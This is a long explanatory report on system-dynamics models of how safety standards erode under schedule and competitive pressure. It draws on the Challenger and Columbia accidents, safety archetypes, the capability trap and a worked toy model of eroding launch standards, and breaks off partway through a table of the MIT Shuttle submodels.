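# System-dynamics models of how safety erodes under schedule and competitive pressure

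## Schedule pressure, accepted risk and the language of feedback models

System dynamics is a method of simulating change over time. A modeller describes an organisation as quantities that rise and fall, connected by feedback loops and delays, and a computer calculates how those quantities change from one week or year to the next. Safety researchers use the method to study organisations that run dangerous technology under pressure to go faster. They focus mainly on programmes that relax their standards because they have launched repeatedly without an accident, and end up taking more risk than their managers realise. The best-known examples come from spaceflight and heavy industry, but researchers have since applied similar reasoning to companies that develop artificial intelligence.

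Much of this thinking goes back to the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986.

### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint against hot gas. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident established that a joint in Challenger's right-hand booster had leaked. It also reconstructed, flight by flight, what NASA and Thiokol had known about the seals.

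Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them, but nobody raised this at the readiness reviews for the next flight. In February 1984 two joints on a single flight came back eroded, and Thiokol gave a rationale for continuing to fly. It calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still sealed in a laboratory test. NASA approved the next launch with that margin of about five per cent.

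Erosion on a flight in April 1985 far exceeded the calculation. In one nozzle joint, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the gas had begun to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which under NASA's rules meant that engineers had to resolve the problem, or show why it would not recur, before the Shuttle flew again. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The top two levels of Shuttle management did not know about the constraint. When a member of the Presidential Commission suggested to Mulloy that his criteria for flight had loosened as the damage increased, he agreed, at least for the case in which the first ring had failed.

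The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, summed up the reasoning as a decision to "lower our standards a little bit because we got away with it last time". A safe return is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the Shuttle programme. If every launch had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38% (0.96^24).

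### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The day before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F at the planned hour. In the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the joints were at 53°F and soot blew past the first ring in several of them. Thiokol's engineers asked for a telephone conference with Marshall and recommended against launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers reacted badly, and George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled. Thiokol's people left the line for about half an hour, during which a senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest for delay, said that none of the engineers in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

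However, Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when Marshall asked him to, and somebody pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. The managers looked at the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern by temperature. Nobody compared these with the undamaged flights that night, although the data were available. The Presidential Commission later made this comparison and found that rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four of the flights at 63°F or colder.

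Participants were struck afterwards by how the burden of proof had reversed. At an ordinary review, Thiokol had to show that its motor was ready. Lund told the Presidential Commission that the roles had switched that evening: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Feynman observed that such proof was impossible, since earlier rings had survived. Poor data stop a launch when engineers must show that it is safe, but let it go ahead when they must show that it is unsafe. An organisation can therefore lower its launch standard (how much checking and fixing it requires before it approves a launch) without changing its rules.

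### Calculation or normalisation

One reading of this history is that managers understood the danger and accepted it to keep to the schedule. Sociologists call this the "amoral calculator" account, and some of the testimony fits it. In March 1983 NASA waived its requirement for a backup seal less than a week before a launch. Two officials told the Commission that NASA did this to let that flight go ahead, though the man who signed the waiver denied it. In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote to the company's project director, Allan McDonald, to ask that the O-ring problem be closed in the tracking system, although a Thiokol task force was still looking for a fix. Four days later McDonald asked NASA to close it. When the Commission asked Russell why he had made the request, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center,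 the Commission concluded that managers had known or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. People come to see a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing bad has followed from it. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), Vaughan argued that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely thought it safe, because their organisation had for years given them reasons to think so.

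According to the NASA volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan also wrote most of the chapter on organisational history in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which followed the loss of a second Shuttle. The chapter describes a process that begins when damage first violates the design and engineers analyse it and conclude that the design can tolerate it. That decision becomes a precedent, so later damage of the same kind counts as the design behaving as predicted. When somewhat worse damage does no harm, engineers add it to the experience against which they judge the next case. The chapter also rejects Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because a player knows that the next shot may kill, whereas NASA's managers, taking one flight at a time, saw a minor nuisance with a repair on the way.

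Whether NASA managers knowingly traded safety for schedule depends on what they believed about the risks. The Board noted that NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months, over faults it regarded as dangerous, such as wiring malfunctions. This is evidence against the idea that managers simply put the schedule before lives, although a calculating manager might also stop for the obvious dangers and gamble on the doubtful ones. Vaughan's account explains more of the O-ring record, in particular the engineers' own repeated findings that the damage was tolerable. But the Board held that schedule and budget influenced what NASA did about the flaws as much as the official definition of the risk did.

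The two accounts call for different models. If managers are calculating the risk, their estimate of the danger stays roughly right, and heavier penalties should change their decision. On Vaughan's account, their estimate falls as safe flights accumulate, so a model needs separate quantities for the residual hazard (the dangerous faults and unknowns still in the system at launch) and the hazard managers perceive. Penalties do little in such a model because managers believe they are already complying.

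### Where the pressure comes from

In 1985 NASA published a projection of 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, and the Presidential Commission found that even this rate strained the system. AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018), drawing on the Commission's evidence, reports that contract workers at the launch site worked 72-hour weeks. In a passage quoted by UPI (1986), the Commission also suggested that past success had helped managers forget that the Shuttle was still in a research and development phase.

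Schedule pressure is the push that comes from a gap between promised and actual dates. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how pressures on cost and effort move a whole organisation. In his model, every possible way of doing a job is a point on a map with three borders. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe, so that an accident can follow. People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers favour the ones that save money, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and staff keep the ones that save effort, which moves it away from overload. Together, these choices make the work drift towards the safety border, though nobody chose to go there. Managers notice a budget overrun and staff notice exhaustion, but the safety border is hard to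 see until somebody crosses it. A safety campaign pushes the work back from that border for as long as the campaign lasts.

Vaughan explains why insiders stop noticing that they have moved, and Rasmussen's picture adds a reason why the movement tends to go one way. But the picture has no units, so nobody at NASA could have used it to measure the distance to the border.

It is also unclear how common such drift is. Marais and Leveson argue in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* that most accidents in complex systems can be seen as a migration towards higher risk, but the evidence for this comes mainly from accidents. Organisations that drift and then recover are seldom the subject of a public inquiry. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own case studies, which establish how the process works but not how often it ends badly.

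Competitive pressure is the push to launch sooner because of what rivals have released or are about to release. Boeing's 737 MAX is an example. When Airbus announced its A320neo, Boeing modified the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because this was faster and cheaper. Barkett and colleagues trace the flight-control software behind the crashes of 2018 and 2019 to that choice. Competitive pressure had little to do with the Shuttle's flight rate. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reproduces the Commission's finding that the "relentless pressure" on NASA came from the country's reliance on the Shuttle as its principal launcher.

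An organisation can relieve schedule pressure on its own. NASA could close the gap between promised and actual flights by flying more or promising less, and the Commission told it to set a flight rate that matched its resources. Boeing could also have changed its timetable, but Airbus would still have had a newer aircraft to sell. A model of competitive pressure therefore has to include the rival, whose next move may depend on what the first company does.

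### What a list of events leaves out

Accident investigators traditionally work backwards along a chain of events. For Challenger the chain would run from the cold night to a stiff ring, a gas leak and the break-up of the vehicle. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, objects that the investigator has to stop somewhere, and tends to stop at a familiar kind of failure, or at the first one with a known cure, or at a person to blame. A repair of the O-ring joint would have left NASA's weak safety organisation as it was, along with its poor problem reporting and its failure to analyse trends. None of these is an event, so none appears in the chain. Leveson credits the Commission with having used an event chain only for the physical cause. (Her own alternative, STAMP, treats accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints;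 it comes up again with the Shuttle models.)

Slow drift is especially easy to miss. The Indian government blamed improper maintenance for the 1984 gas release at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, which killed at least 2,000 people. Marais and Leveson reply that the plant had been moving for years towards a state in which almost any change in routine could have set off an accident. The maintenance error may explain why the release came on that particular night, but not why the plant had become so easy to upset. Drift was also hard to see in the O-ring approvals, because each looked reasonable beside the one before it and only the whole series shows how far the standard had moved.

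### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

System dynamics describes this kind of slow change in terms of stocks and flows. A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, like the water in a bath. A *flow* is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. The stock at the end of a period equals the stock at the beginning, plus what flowed in, minus what flowed out. Unfixed faults, for example, are a stock. If a programme finds ten new faults a month and repairs eight, the backlog grows by two a month, even though the repair team is busy and nothing dramatic happens.

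In a *reinforcing loop*, a change leads to more change in the same direction. Savings earn interest, and the larger balance then earns more interest. This growth starts slowly, and people may overlook it until it is hard to stop.

The O-ring history contains what looks like a small reinforcing loop. Before each flight, technicians blew air into the joint to check the seal, and the air could punch holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there went from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent. Yet when a nozzle ring failed to seal in April 1985, engineers proposed the higher pressure as the cure, because at lower pressure the putty could hide a bad seal. The test meant to catch damage was probably causing some of it, though how much is uncertain because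 NASA had also changed the brand of putty in 1983. Marais and Leveson describe the general pattern, in which a safety fix has a side effect that worsens the problem and people respond by applying more of the fix.

A *balancing loop* counteracts change. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on or off to close the gap between the room's temperature and the one set on its dial. Schedule pressure works in the same way. Managers push for more launches when the programme falls behind, and ease off as it catches up. A balancing loop can still be unsafe, because it moves the system towards whatever target people have set, and a target of 24 flights a year can do considerable harm.

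*Delay* is the time between a cause and its effect. Marais and Leveson use the example of a helmsman in a narrow channel. The ship responds slowly to the rudder, so he turns it further, and the ship then swings towards the opposite bank. In a safety programme, the delay may last years. A manager who cuts inspections sees the saving in this year's budget, but the faults the inspectors would have found may cause no harm for dozens of flights.

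Most organisations contain several feedback loops that pull in opposite directions. Marais and Leveson give the example of a programme to reduce incidents. It makes the system safer, but having fewer incidents also dulls the staff's awareness of danger, which makes the system less safe. Many authors describe such loops only in words or as arrows between boxes. Plus and minus signs on the arrows show the direction of each effect, but not which effect is stronger, or when. To simulate the loops, the modeller has to specify how strongly each quantity affects the next and after how long. A verbal account can leave these assumptions vague, but once they are in a model, other people can dispute them. The modeller can also run experiments that a space agency could not run on itself, such as repeating the same ten years with half the schedule pressure.

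However, the numbers in these models are often hard to justify. No instrument measures complacency, and a modeller who can choose its strength freely can make many different models fit the same accident. A simulation that reproduces the path to a disaster shows that the assumed loops were sufficient to produce it, but showing that those loops operated in the real organisation requires evidence from outside the model.

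## The feedback loops, worked through with numbers

In a loop diagram, a plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities it connects move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions, as long as nothing else changes. A loop with an even number of minus signs, including zero, is reinforcing, and a loop with an odd number is balancing.

Marais and Leveson used this notation to draw what they call safety archetypes, small diagrams of patterns that recur in accidents across industries. They had already spent a lot of time deciding which variables and links belonged in their model of an E. coli outbreak in the Canadian town of Walkerton, and the archetypes give later modellers a starting point. They called the set preliminary, and a later journal version, *Archetypes for organizational safety* (2006), still presents its six archetypes as an initial set.

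### Success raises expectations

Between 1988 and 1995, an improvement programme at a division of an American carmaker cut the average time it took to make electronic components from about fifteen days to less than one. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) draws on interviews with 56 people about this programme and the one that followed it. The company promoted the manager who had led the first programme and put him in charge of product development as well. He asked for a new development process that would raise throughput by 50% in two years, and the division started many new projects in anticipation of the gain. Engineers then had to learn the new tools while carrying more work than before. One of them said the process was good and added, "Someday I'd like to work on a project that actually uses it."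 The second programme missed most of its objectives.

The loop has four arrows, all marked plus. Better performance leads managers to set a higher target, which widens the gap between target and performance. The wider gap increases pressure, and under pressure people work harder and performance improves again. Because every arrow is positive, the loop is reinforcing, and the target keeps rising as people approach it, until they have no more hours to give. A launch programme can fall into the same pattern, because a manager whose programme has just flown nine times in a year will find it hard to argue for eight.

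Marais and Leveson draw a related loop for technology. Technical advances improve performance, which encourages further advances, while engineers' understanding of the dangers falls further behind. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software probably mistook a spurious signal from the legs for a touchdown and shut the engines off too early.

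### Quiet periods and complacency

In the complacency archetype, an organisation has many accidents, so its managers and regulators increase oversight. More oversight means more training and inspection (plus), more inspection lowers the risk (minus), and a lower risk means fewer accidents (plus). Once accidents are rare, people start to resent the oversight as draconian and expensive (minus). That resentment, along with budget pressure, then reduces oversight (minus).

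That makes three minus signs, so complacency is a balancing loop. It matches the amount of oversight to the number of recent accidents. This would be a fairly sensible way to set a budget if accidents responded immediately to a cut in inspections, but they usually don't. Marais and Leveson point out that the accident rate stays low for a while after a cut, which makes the new level of oversight look about right. When accidents do begin, few people connect them with a decision made years earlier.

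Marais later added another causal link. The repairs an organisation makes after an accident also make it feel safer, which encourages the next round of cuts. She proposes setting the level of oversight according to the risk itself, without waiting for accidents. That would work if somebody could measure the risk while nothing was going wrong, but this is difficult.

### Lower goals and quick fixes

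An organisation that is less safe than it wants to be can close the gap by improving safety or by lowering its goal. Each is a balancing loop. An inspection programme costs money straight away and may take years to show results, while a lower goal closes the gap on the day managers adopt it and removes the pressure to improve. Marais and Leveson add a reinforcing loop, in which each time managers lower the goal, the next reduction becomes easier. In Vaughan's account of the O-rings, the goal also moved, although nobody there thought they were lowering it.

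Managers can lower a safety goal without admitting it by repeatedly postponing its deadline or by reorganising. After Challenger, NASA created a headquarters safety office under an associate administrator and presented it as one of its main improvements. Marais and Leveson judge that this reorganisation failed in the long term because many of the old weaknesses were visible again after Columbia. They recommend tying safety goals to an outside standard, as regulators do for nuclear power. Marais adds that this requires organisations to follow the standard, whether by choice or because of inspections and penalties.

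Quick fixes appeal to managers for the same reason. Suppose an aircraft's rudder fails because of poor maintenance, and the airline improves its rudder procedures. This makes another rudder failure less likely, so the fix works as a balancing loop. It also makes everyone feel they have dealt with the problem. But if the mechanics did poor work because managers were pushing aircraft through the hangar too fast, the same pressure will cause trouble in another part of the aircraft.

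Marais found the pattern in Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson's research on hospital nurses. A nurse who finds equipment missing typically solves the problem herself as quickly as she can and gets back to work. The patient is fine, but nobody with the authority to change the supply system hears about the problem, so it recurs. Nurses who spend their days working around it grow too tired to look for its cause. Hospitals unintentionally encourage this by valuing vigilance and independence in nurses.

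### Learning from incidents

Incidents can counteract all of this. An incident leads to an investigation, which leads to repairs and fresh attention, and these reduce further incidents. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) proposes that organisations build a formal system for learning from incidents. He sees this as a bridge between two schools of thought, one holding that complex systems inevitably produce accidents and the other that the right kind of organisation can prevent them.

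The loop weakens as it succeeds, because rarer incidents give people less to learn from. The safety researcher René Amalberti argued that this matters most in what he called ultra-safe systems, which have fewer than one disaster in ten million events. Marais and Leveson follow him in suggesting that an organisation may have to tolerate some incidents, and even some accidents, to protect itself from disastrous ones. Few regulators could defend such a policy in public. Marais later offered an easier alternative, lowering the threshold for what counts as an incident as the serious ones disappear, so that investigators always have something to investigate.

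A backup can also hide faults that people might have learned from. Marais and Leveson describe an Air Force system with two relief valves, in which the operator was supposed to open the second if the first failed. When the first valve failed to open, its indicator lights still came on, because they showed only that power had reached the valve. The operator therefore didn't open the second valve, and the system exploded. The engineers had been so confident in the backup that they saw no need to examine the wiring.

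Organisations can also discourage people from reporting incidents. When the US Federal Aviation Administration promised not to prosecute pilots who reported near-collisions, reports tripled. When it withdrew the promise, they fell to a sixth, though pilots were presumably flying much as before. Companies make a similar mistake when they reward the workers with the fewest reported incidents. Marais and Leveson cite a study of the California construction industry which found that such schemes can reduce safety. A fall in reports may therefore mean that the work has become safer, or only that people are reporting fewer of the incidents that occur.

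### The capability trap

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why organisations cut maintenance even when they know it pays for itself. It draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil.

The main stock in their model is capability, roughly how much good output an hour of work produces. Maintenance, training and improvement add to it, with a delay of a few months for simple machinery and several years for something like product development. Wear and outdated procedures reduce it.

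When output falls short of the target, managers press for more. Staff give up their breaks and work overtime, and when they run out of hours, they take time from maintenance. Output rises immediately because machines due for servicing keep running. Repenning and Sterman call this the Shortcuts loop. It is a balancing loop because, in the short run, it narrows the gap between output and the target.

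The damage comes through a slower loop, which they call Reinvestment. Less maintenance means less capability (plus), and less capability means less output (plus). Lower output widens the gap (minus), the wider gap increases the pressure (plus), and the pressure cuts maintenance time further (minus). Two minus signs make the loop reinforcing. It can also build capability, because better machines leave staff more time to improve them, but in most of the organisations they studied it reduced capability.

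In an invented example of this trap, a crew spends 32 hours a week on production and 8 on maintenance, and makes 10 parts per production hour, or 320 a week. The manager moves the 8 hours to production and output jumps to 400. Without maintenance, capability then falls by 5% a week, so output drops to 380, 361, 343 and 326 over the next four weeks. In the sixth week it is 310, lower than before the change. If the manager now returns the 8 hours to maintenance, output is only 248, because the crew has fewer production hours and worse machines. This is the only way out of the trap, but for some weeks it makes output worse.

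Managers can't see this happening, and what they can see misleads them. Repenning and Sterman imagine managers who need six more hours of production from each worker every week. Under pressure, the workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing and quietly take the other four from maintenance and training. Output rises by six hours' worth. The managers conclude that each worker had been slacking for six hours a week, three times the true figure, and that pressure works. When output falls months later, they apply more pressure.

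The chemical company Du Pont offers some evidence that organisations can escape these loops. In 1991 it found that it was spending 10 to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time. A team there built a system-dynamics model and turned it into a role-playing game that let staff experience the consequences of their maintenance decisions in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by 20% on average at the plants that adopted the programme, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, then adopted the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which managers had learned from the game to expect. Later the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by a factor of four.

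These figures are encouraging, but they don't come from a controlled trial. The Du Pont plants that joined may already have been better run. The Lima results come from industry conference papers and a personal communication, and the refinery's staff were working under the threat of closure for part of the period. The cases support the idea that a plant can recover if its managers accept a temporary drop in performance first. They are weaker evidence of how common the trap is. However, *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, applies the theory to cases as varied as child protection, American health care and the collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minnesota.

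Marais adapted the trap by replacing capability with safety. The loops stay much the same, but managers get far less feedback. In a factory, neglected pumps break within months and cost money to repair, but a launch programme that neglects its checks may still fly on time for years.

### A small model of eroding standards

The following model calculates how a launch standard erodes during a quiet period. The calculation is original to this report, and its round numbers don't describe any real organisation.

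Let H be the residual hazard, counted as the number of open hazards at launch. Every launch adds 10 new ones, through wear, new equipment or changed procedures. Before the next launch, the organisation fixes a share e of all the hazards then open, and e stands for the launch standard. The hazards remaining at launch t are

H(t) = (1 − e(t)) × (H(t−1) + 10).

If e never changes, H settles at the level where each round of fixing removes 10 hazards, as many as each launch adds. Setting H(t) equal to H(t−1) gives H = 10(1 − e)/e. Halving the standard e from 0.5 to 0.25 therefore triples the level at which H settles, from 10 to 30.

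To add normalisation, we assume that managers take every uneventful launch as a sign that they are checking slightly more than they need to, and that e falls by 5% of its current value with each one. The programme starts with e at 0.5 and H at 10, so e is 0.475 at launch 1. The probability of an accident at each launch is 1 − exp(−0.001H), which is about 1% when H is 10. The table shows how the programme changes as long as no accident occurs.

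| Launch | Launch standard, e | Hazards fixed before launch | Residual hazard, H | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.475 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.387 | 8.9 | 14.2 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.299 | 8.7 | 20.3 | 2.0% |
| 15 | 0.232 | 8.4 | 27.8 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 0.179 | 8.1 | 36.9 | 3.6% |

Over 20 launches, erosion roughly doubles the programme's chance of at least one accident, from 18% if e stays at 0.5 to 36%.

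The third column may be the most worrying. By launch 20 the organisation is fixing 18% of its open hazards instead of 50%, but the number it fixes has only fallen from 10 to about 8, because there are so many more open hazards. A manager who counts completed repairs would see a safety team doing nearly as much as ever. Counting the backlog would reveal the problem, but the count would leave out hazards that nobody has found.

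H also lags behind e. If erosion stopped at launch 20, with e fixed at 0.179, H would still climb to about 46.

### How little ten quiet launches reveal

Suppose an outsider sees only whether each launch ends in an accident, and wants to know whether the programme has held its standard at 0.5 or let it erode by 5% with each launch. The probability of ten launches without an accident is 90.5% if the standard held and 86.1% if it was eroding. The likelihood ratio of erosion to no erosion is therefore 0.95.

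A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean that she had learned nothing from the record. At 0.95, if she began by thinking the two cases equally likely, she should now put the chance of erosion at 49%. Meanwhile, the hazard in an eroding programme has doubled. After twenty quiet launches, her estimate would fall only to 44%, and the hazard would have nearly quadrupled.

She would need 38 launches in a row without an accident to have even three-to-one evidence that standards had held. If standards were eroding, the programme would have a 78% chance of an accident within those 38 launches, so she would be much more likely to learn of the erosion from an accident than from the statistics.

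Managers in the model lower e by 5% after each launch, though the evidence barely justifies any change. Experiments would be needed to show whether real people react to quiet periods this way.

Near misses would make erosion much easier to detect. If they happen 100 times as often as accidents, a programme with H at 10 has one per launch on average. Over 20 launches, a programme that held its standard would expect 20 near misses and an eroding one 44, a difference too large to blame on chance. After only ten launches, the expected numbers would be 10 and 15, which is at least a reason to look more closely. This depends on honest reporting. If staff were reporting only 27% of near misses by launch 20, the eroding programme would still log one per launch and look normal.

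### Slow repair and the sawtooth

Now suppose managers notice the problem after launch 20 and restore e to 0.5. The hazard at the next four launches is 23.4, 16.7, 13.4 and 11.7. Each launch halves the excess over 10, so the risk stays above its old level for a while after the programme returns to its old standard.

Even this is optimistic, because the safety team would have to fix 23 hazards before the first of those launches, when it had been fixing 8. If it could fix only 12 per launch, the backlog would shrink by 2 each time and take 13 or 14 launches to get back to 10. If it could fix only 10, the backlog would never shrink. The capability trap makes this worse, since a team that has spent years cutting corners may not have the people or tools to fix so many hazards at once. Stopping launches is more effective, because no new hazards arrive in the meantime. Launch 20 leaves 46.9 hazards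 open, the 36.9 it flew with and the 10 it added. With the programme grounded, two rounds of fixing half the backlog would bring that down to 11.7, which would take four rounds if launches continued.

Suppose instead that only an accident restores the standard, and that e then begins to erode again. Plotted over time, e forms a sawtooth, jumping to 0.5 after each accident and declining until the next. If the accident comes at launch 20, H falls to 14.4 at the fourth launch afterwards, still above 10, and then rises. By the 21st launch after the accident, it is at 36.9 again. The teeth would be uneven because accidents come at random. Half of all eroding programmes would have their first accident by launch 26, compared with launch 70 for programmes that held their standard.

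Marais describes a similar cycle but gives a different reason for it. An organisation can launch when it should have waited, or wait when it could safely have launched, and it cannot rule out both mistakes. After an accident, it guards against launching too soon and misses opportunities as a result. When NASA missed a launch date for its ASTRO mission, for example, scientists lost a chance to observe Halley's comet, which would not return for about 76 years. The missed opportunities mount up until managers start guarding against needless delay, and the chance of an accident rises again. She sees this in NASA's shift from "prove it's safe" during Apollo to "prove it's not safe" before both Shuttle losses.

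Standards slip in the worked model because nothing goes wrong, and in Marais's cycle because caution is expensive. Both mechanisms would produce a sawtooth, so an investigator can't tell from the shape alone which one is operating. Two Shuttle accidents seventeen years apart are also too few to establish that a cycle exists.

### Which results depend on the numbers

The speed of erosion matters a great deal, but nobody has measured it for this model. The next table varies only that speed.

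| Fall in e per quiet launch | H after 20 launches | Chance of 20 launches without an accident | Likelihood ratio after 10 quiet launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 82% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 18.9 | 75% | 0.98 |
| 5% | 36.9 | 64% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 74.9 | 47% | 0.90 |

The hazard after 20 launches varies almost eightfold, so 36.9 is not a forecast. The inference result is more robust. Even when the standard falls by 10% with each launch, ten uneventful launches are poor evidence about whether it is falling.

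That result depends on accidents being rare. If each hazard were ten times as dangerous, the likelihood ratio after ten quiet launches would be 0.61, and the record would start to provide evidence about whether standards were slipping. But even a programme that held its standard would then have only a 37% chance of getting through ten launches without an accident. If each hazard were a tenth as dangerous, the ratio would be 0.995. A safety record therefore provides less evidence about slipping standards when the technology is safer.

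The number of new hazards per launch, 10, matters less than it appears to, because doubling both it and the starting backlog while halving the danger of each hazard would leave every probability unchanged.

Other results depend on the model's structure rather than its numbers. Nothing in the model stops e from falling towards zero, and H grows without limit as it does. If a regulator kept e at or above 0.25, H would level off at 30, which supports the case for the outside standards that Marais and Leveson recommend. The model includes only one organisation. A competitor would also push e down, independently of the organisation's own launches.

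The model has no tipping point either. Restoring e always brings the hazard down, however large the backlog, because the organisation can always fix half of whatever it finds. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) modelled an organisation that handles a steady stream of ordinary interruptions. It copes up to a point, but if too many accumulate, the backlog starts to make itself worse. If hazards behave like those interruptions, a programme that waits too long may not be able to bring them down by returning to its old standard.

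## Models of the Space Shuttle programme

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the Space Shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven crew members. Researchers at MIT soon began to model how safety at NASA had eroded before the accident. Within four years they had simulated both the Shuttle programme and the development of its planned successor.

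### Foam, budgets and a deadline

The Shuttle's specifications did not allow debris from the external tank to hit the vehicle, but foam came off the tank on most of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. Challenger's O-rings had a similar history. In October 2002, foam hit one of the boosters. It came from the same part of the tank as the foam that later hit Columbia. NASA asked the engineers responsible for the tank to find the cause, but it launched the next flight, and then Columbia, before they had finished.

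According to the Board, the Shuttle's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade. NASA had handed much of the programme's daily work to contractors. Programme managers could in effect buy as much or as little safety advice as they wanted, and careers in safety had lost prestige.

NASA had promised to launch the last part of the American core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Shuttle flights had to carry the parts up in order, and by December 2002 the schedule had no slack left. If NASA had grounded the fleet to investigate foam loss, it would almost certainly have missed the date.

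### The first diagram

The MIT group, led by Nancy Leveson, began with a loop diagram that Nicolas Dulac drew after the accident. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) explains the diagram's three main loops.

"Pushing the Limit" is a reinforcing loop. Outside pressure leads managers to demand more launches, and the programme launches more often. This success raises expectations, which increases the pressure. Much the same loop affected the carmaker in the previous section, whose first improvement programme raised the targets for its second.

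Dulac drew this loop inside a larger balancing loop called "Limits to Success". Pressure to launch lowers the priority of safety, so the programme puts less effort into safety and becomes less safe. More accidents follow, and they interrupt the success that had raised expectations.

The third loop, "Problems have been fixed", is the complacency archetype from the previous section applied to the Shuttle's safety effort. Budget cuts reduce that effort further. Safety work also delays launches, which gives managers under pressure another reason to cut it.

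The group turned the diagram into a small simulation, in which the level of risk oscillated. Risk rose slowly and unnoticed for years while safety efforts declined. Dulac and colleagues' main lesson, which they called counter-intuitive, was that NASA should examine safety carefully when the programme seems highly successful.

This advice follows almost directly from the complacency loop, which the group assumed. The simulation therefore can't establish that NASA was complacent, but it helps show when complacency would be most dangerous.

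The simple model was popular at NASA, and the group found it useful for discussing the accident with managers and astronauts. Like the archetypes, it pointed to outside safety standards as a remedy. But it was too crude to compare detailed policies, so the group started on a larger model.

### Joining STAMP to system dynamics

Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Each level of an organisation imposes constraints on the level below and receives reports of progress and problems from it. For instance, Congress sets NASA's budget, headquarters sets policy for the programmes, and programme managers set requirements for engineers. Everyone who controls something has a mental model of it, and an accident can follow when that model is wrong. For example, a mission manager who believed that foam was only a maintenance issue had no reason to stop a launch.

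An analyst draws these relationships as a chart and looks for gaps, such as a warning that never reaches the person who could act on it. The chart describes a single moment, so it may show that a reporting line is missing, but not why people stopped using it over ten years. The MIT group used system dynamics to simulate how controls weaken over time.

*A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, by Dulac, Owens and colleagues, describes how to combine the two methods. A modeller usually starts with a problem and adds loops one at a time. In the hybrid method, she chooses a hazard, picks out the parts of the control chart that affect it, and builds a small simulation of each part. She then connects the simulations in the same way the chart connects the parts. This makes the model easier to check, because she can show each simulation to people who do the work it represents.

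In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) tried to chart who controlled what in the Shuttle programme, but concluded that the structure was "too much of a mess to provide a useful model". They were also reluctant to bother people who were busy preparing the Shuttle to fly again. They put most of their effort into simulating the programme's behaviour instead.

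### Nine linked submodels

The group built the Shuttle model from interviews with current and former NASA employees and from Leveson's long experience with the agency, including service on its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. They also drew on books, press articles, and official reports on the two Shuttle accidents and on several failed or troubled robotic missions. They divided the model into nine parts so that each was small enough to understand.

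| Submodel | What it calculates | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| Launch rate | How often the Shuttle flies | Managers' expectations, the backlog of promised flights, safety delays |
| Perceived success | How successful senior managers think the programme is | Successful launches, accidents |
| Safety resources | The share of NASA's budget that goes to safety | Schedule pressure, expectations, recent accidents |
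| Safety status | The prestige and power of the safety organisation | Management priorities, rewards, the quality of its leaders |
| Knowledge and staffing | The experience of safety staff, and whether NASA has enough of them to oversee contractors | Hiring, departures, the share of work contractors do |
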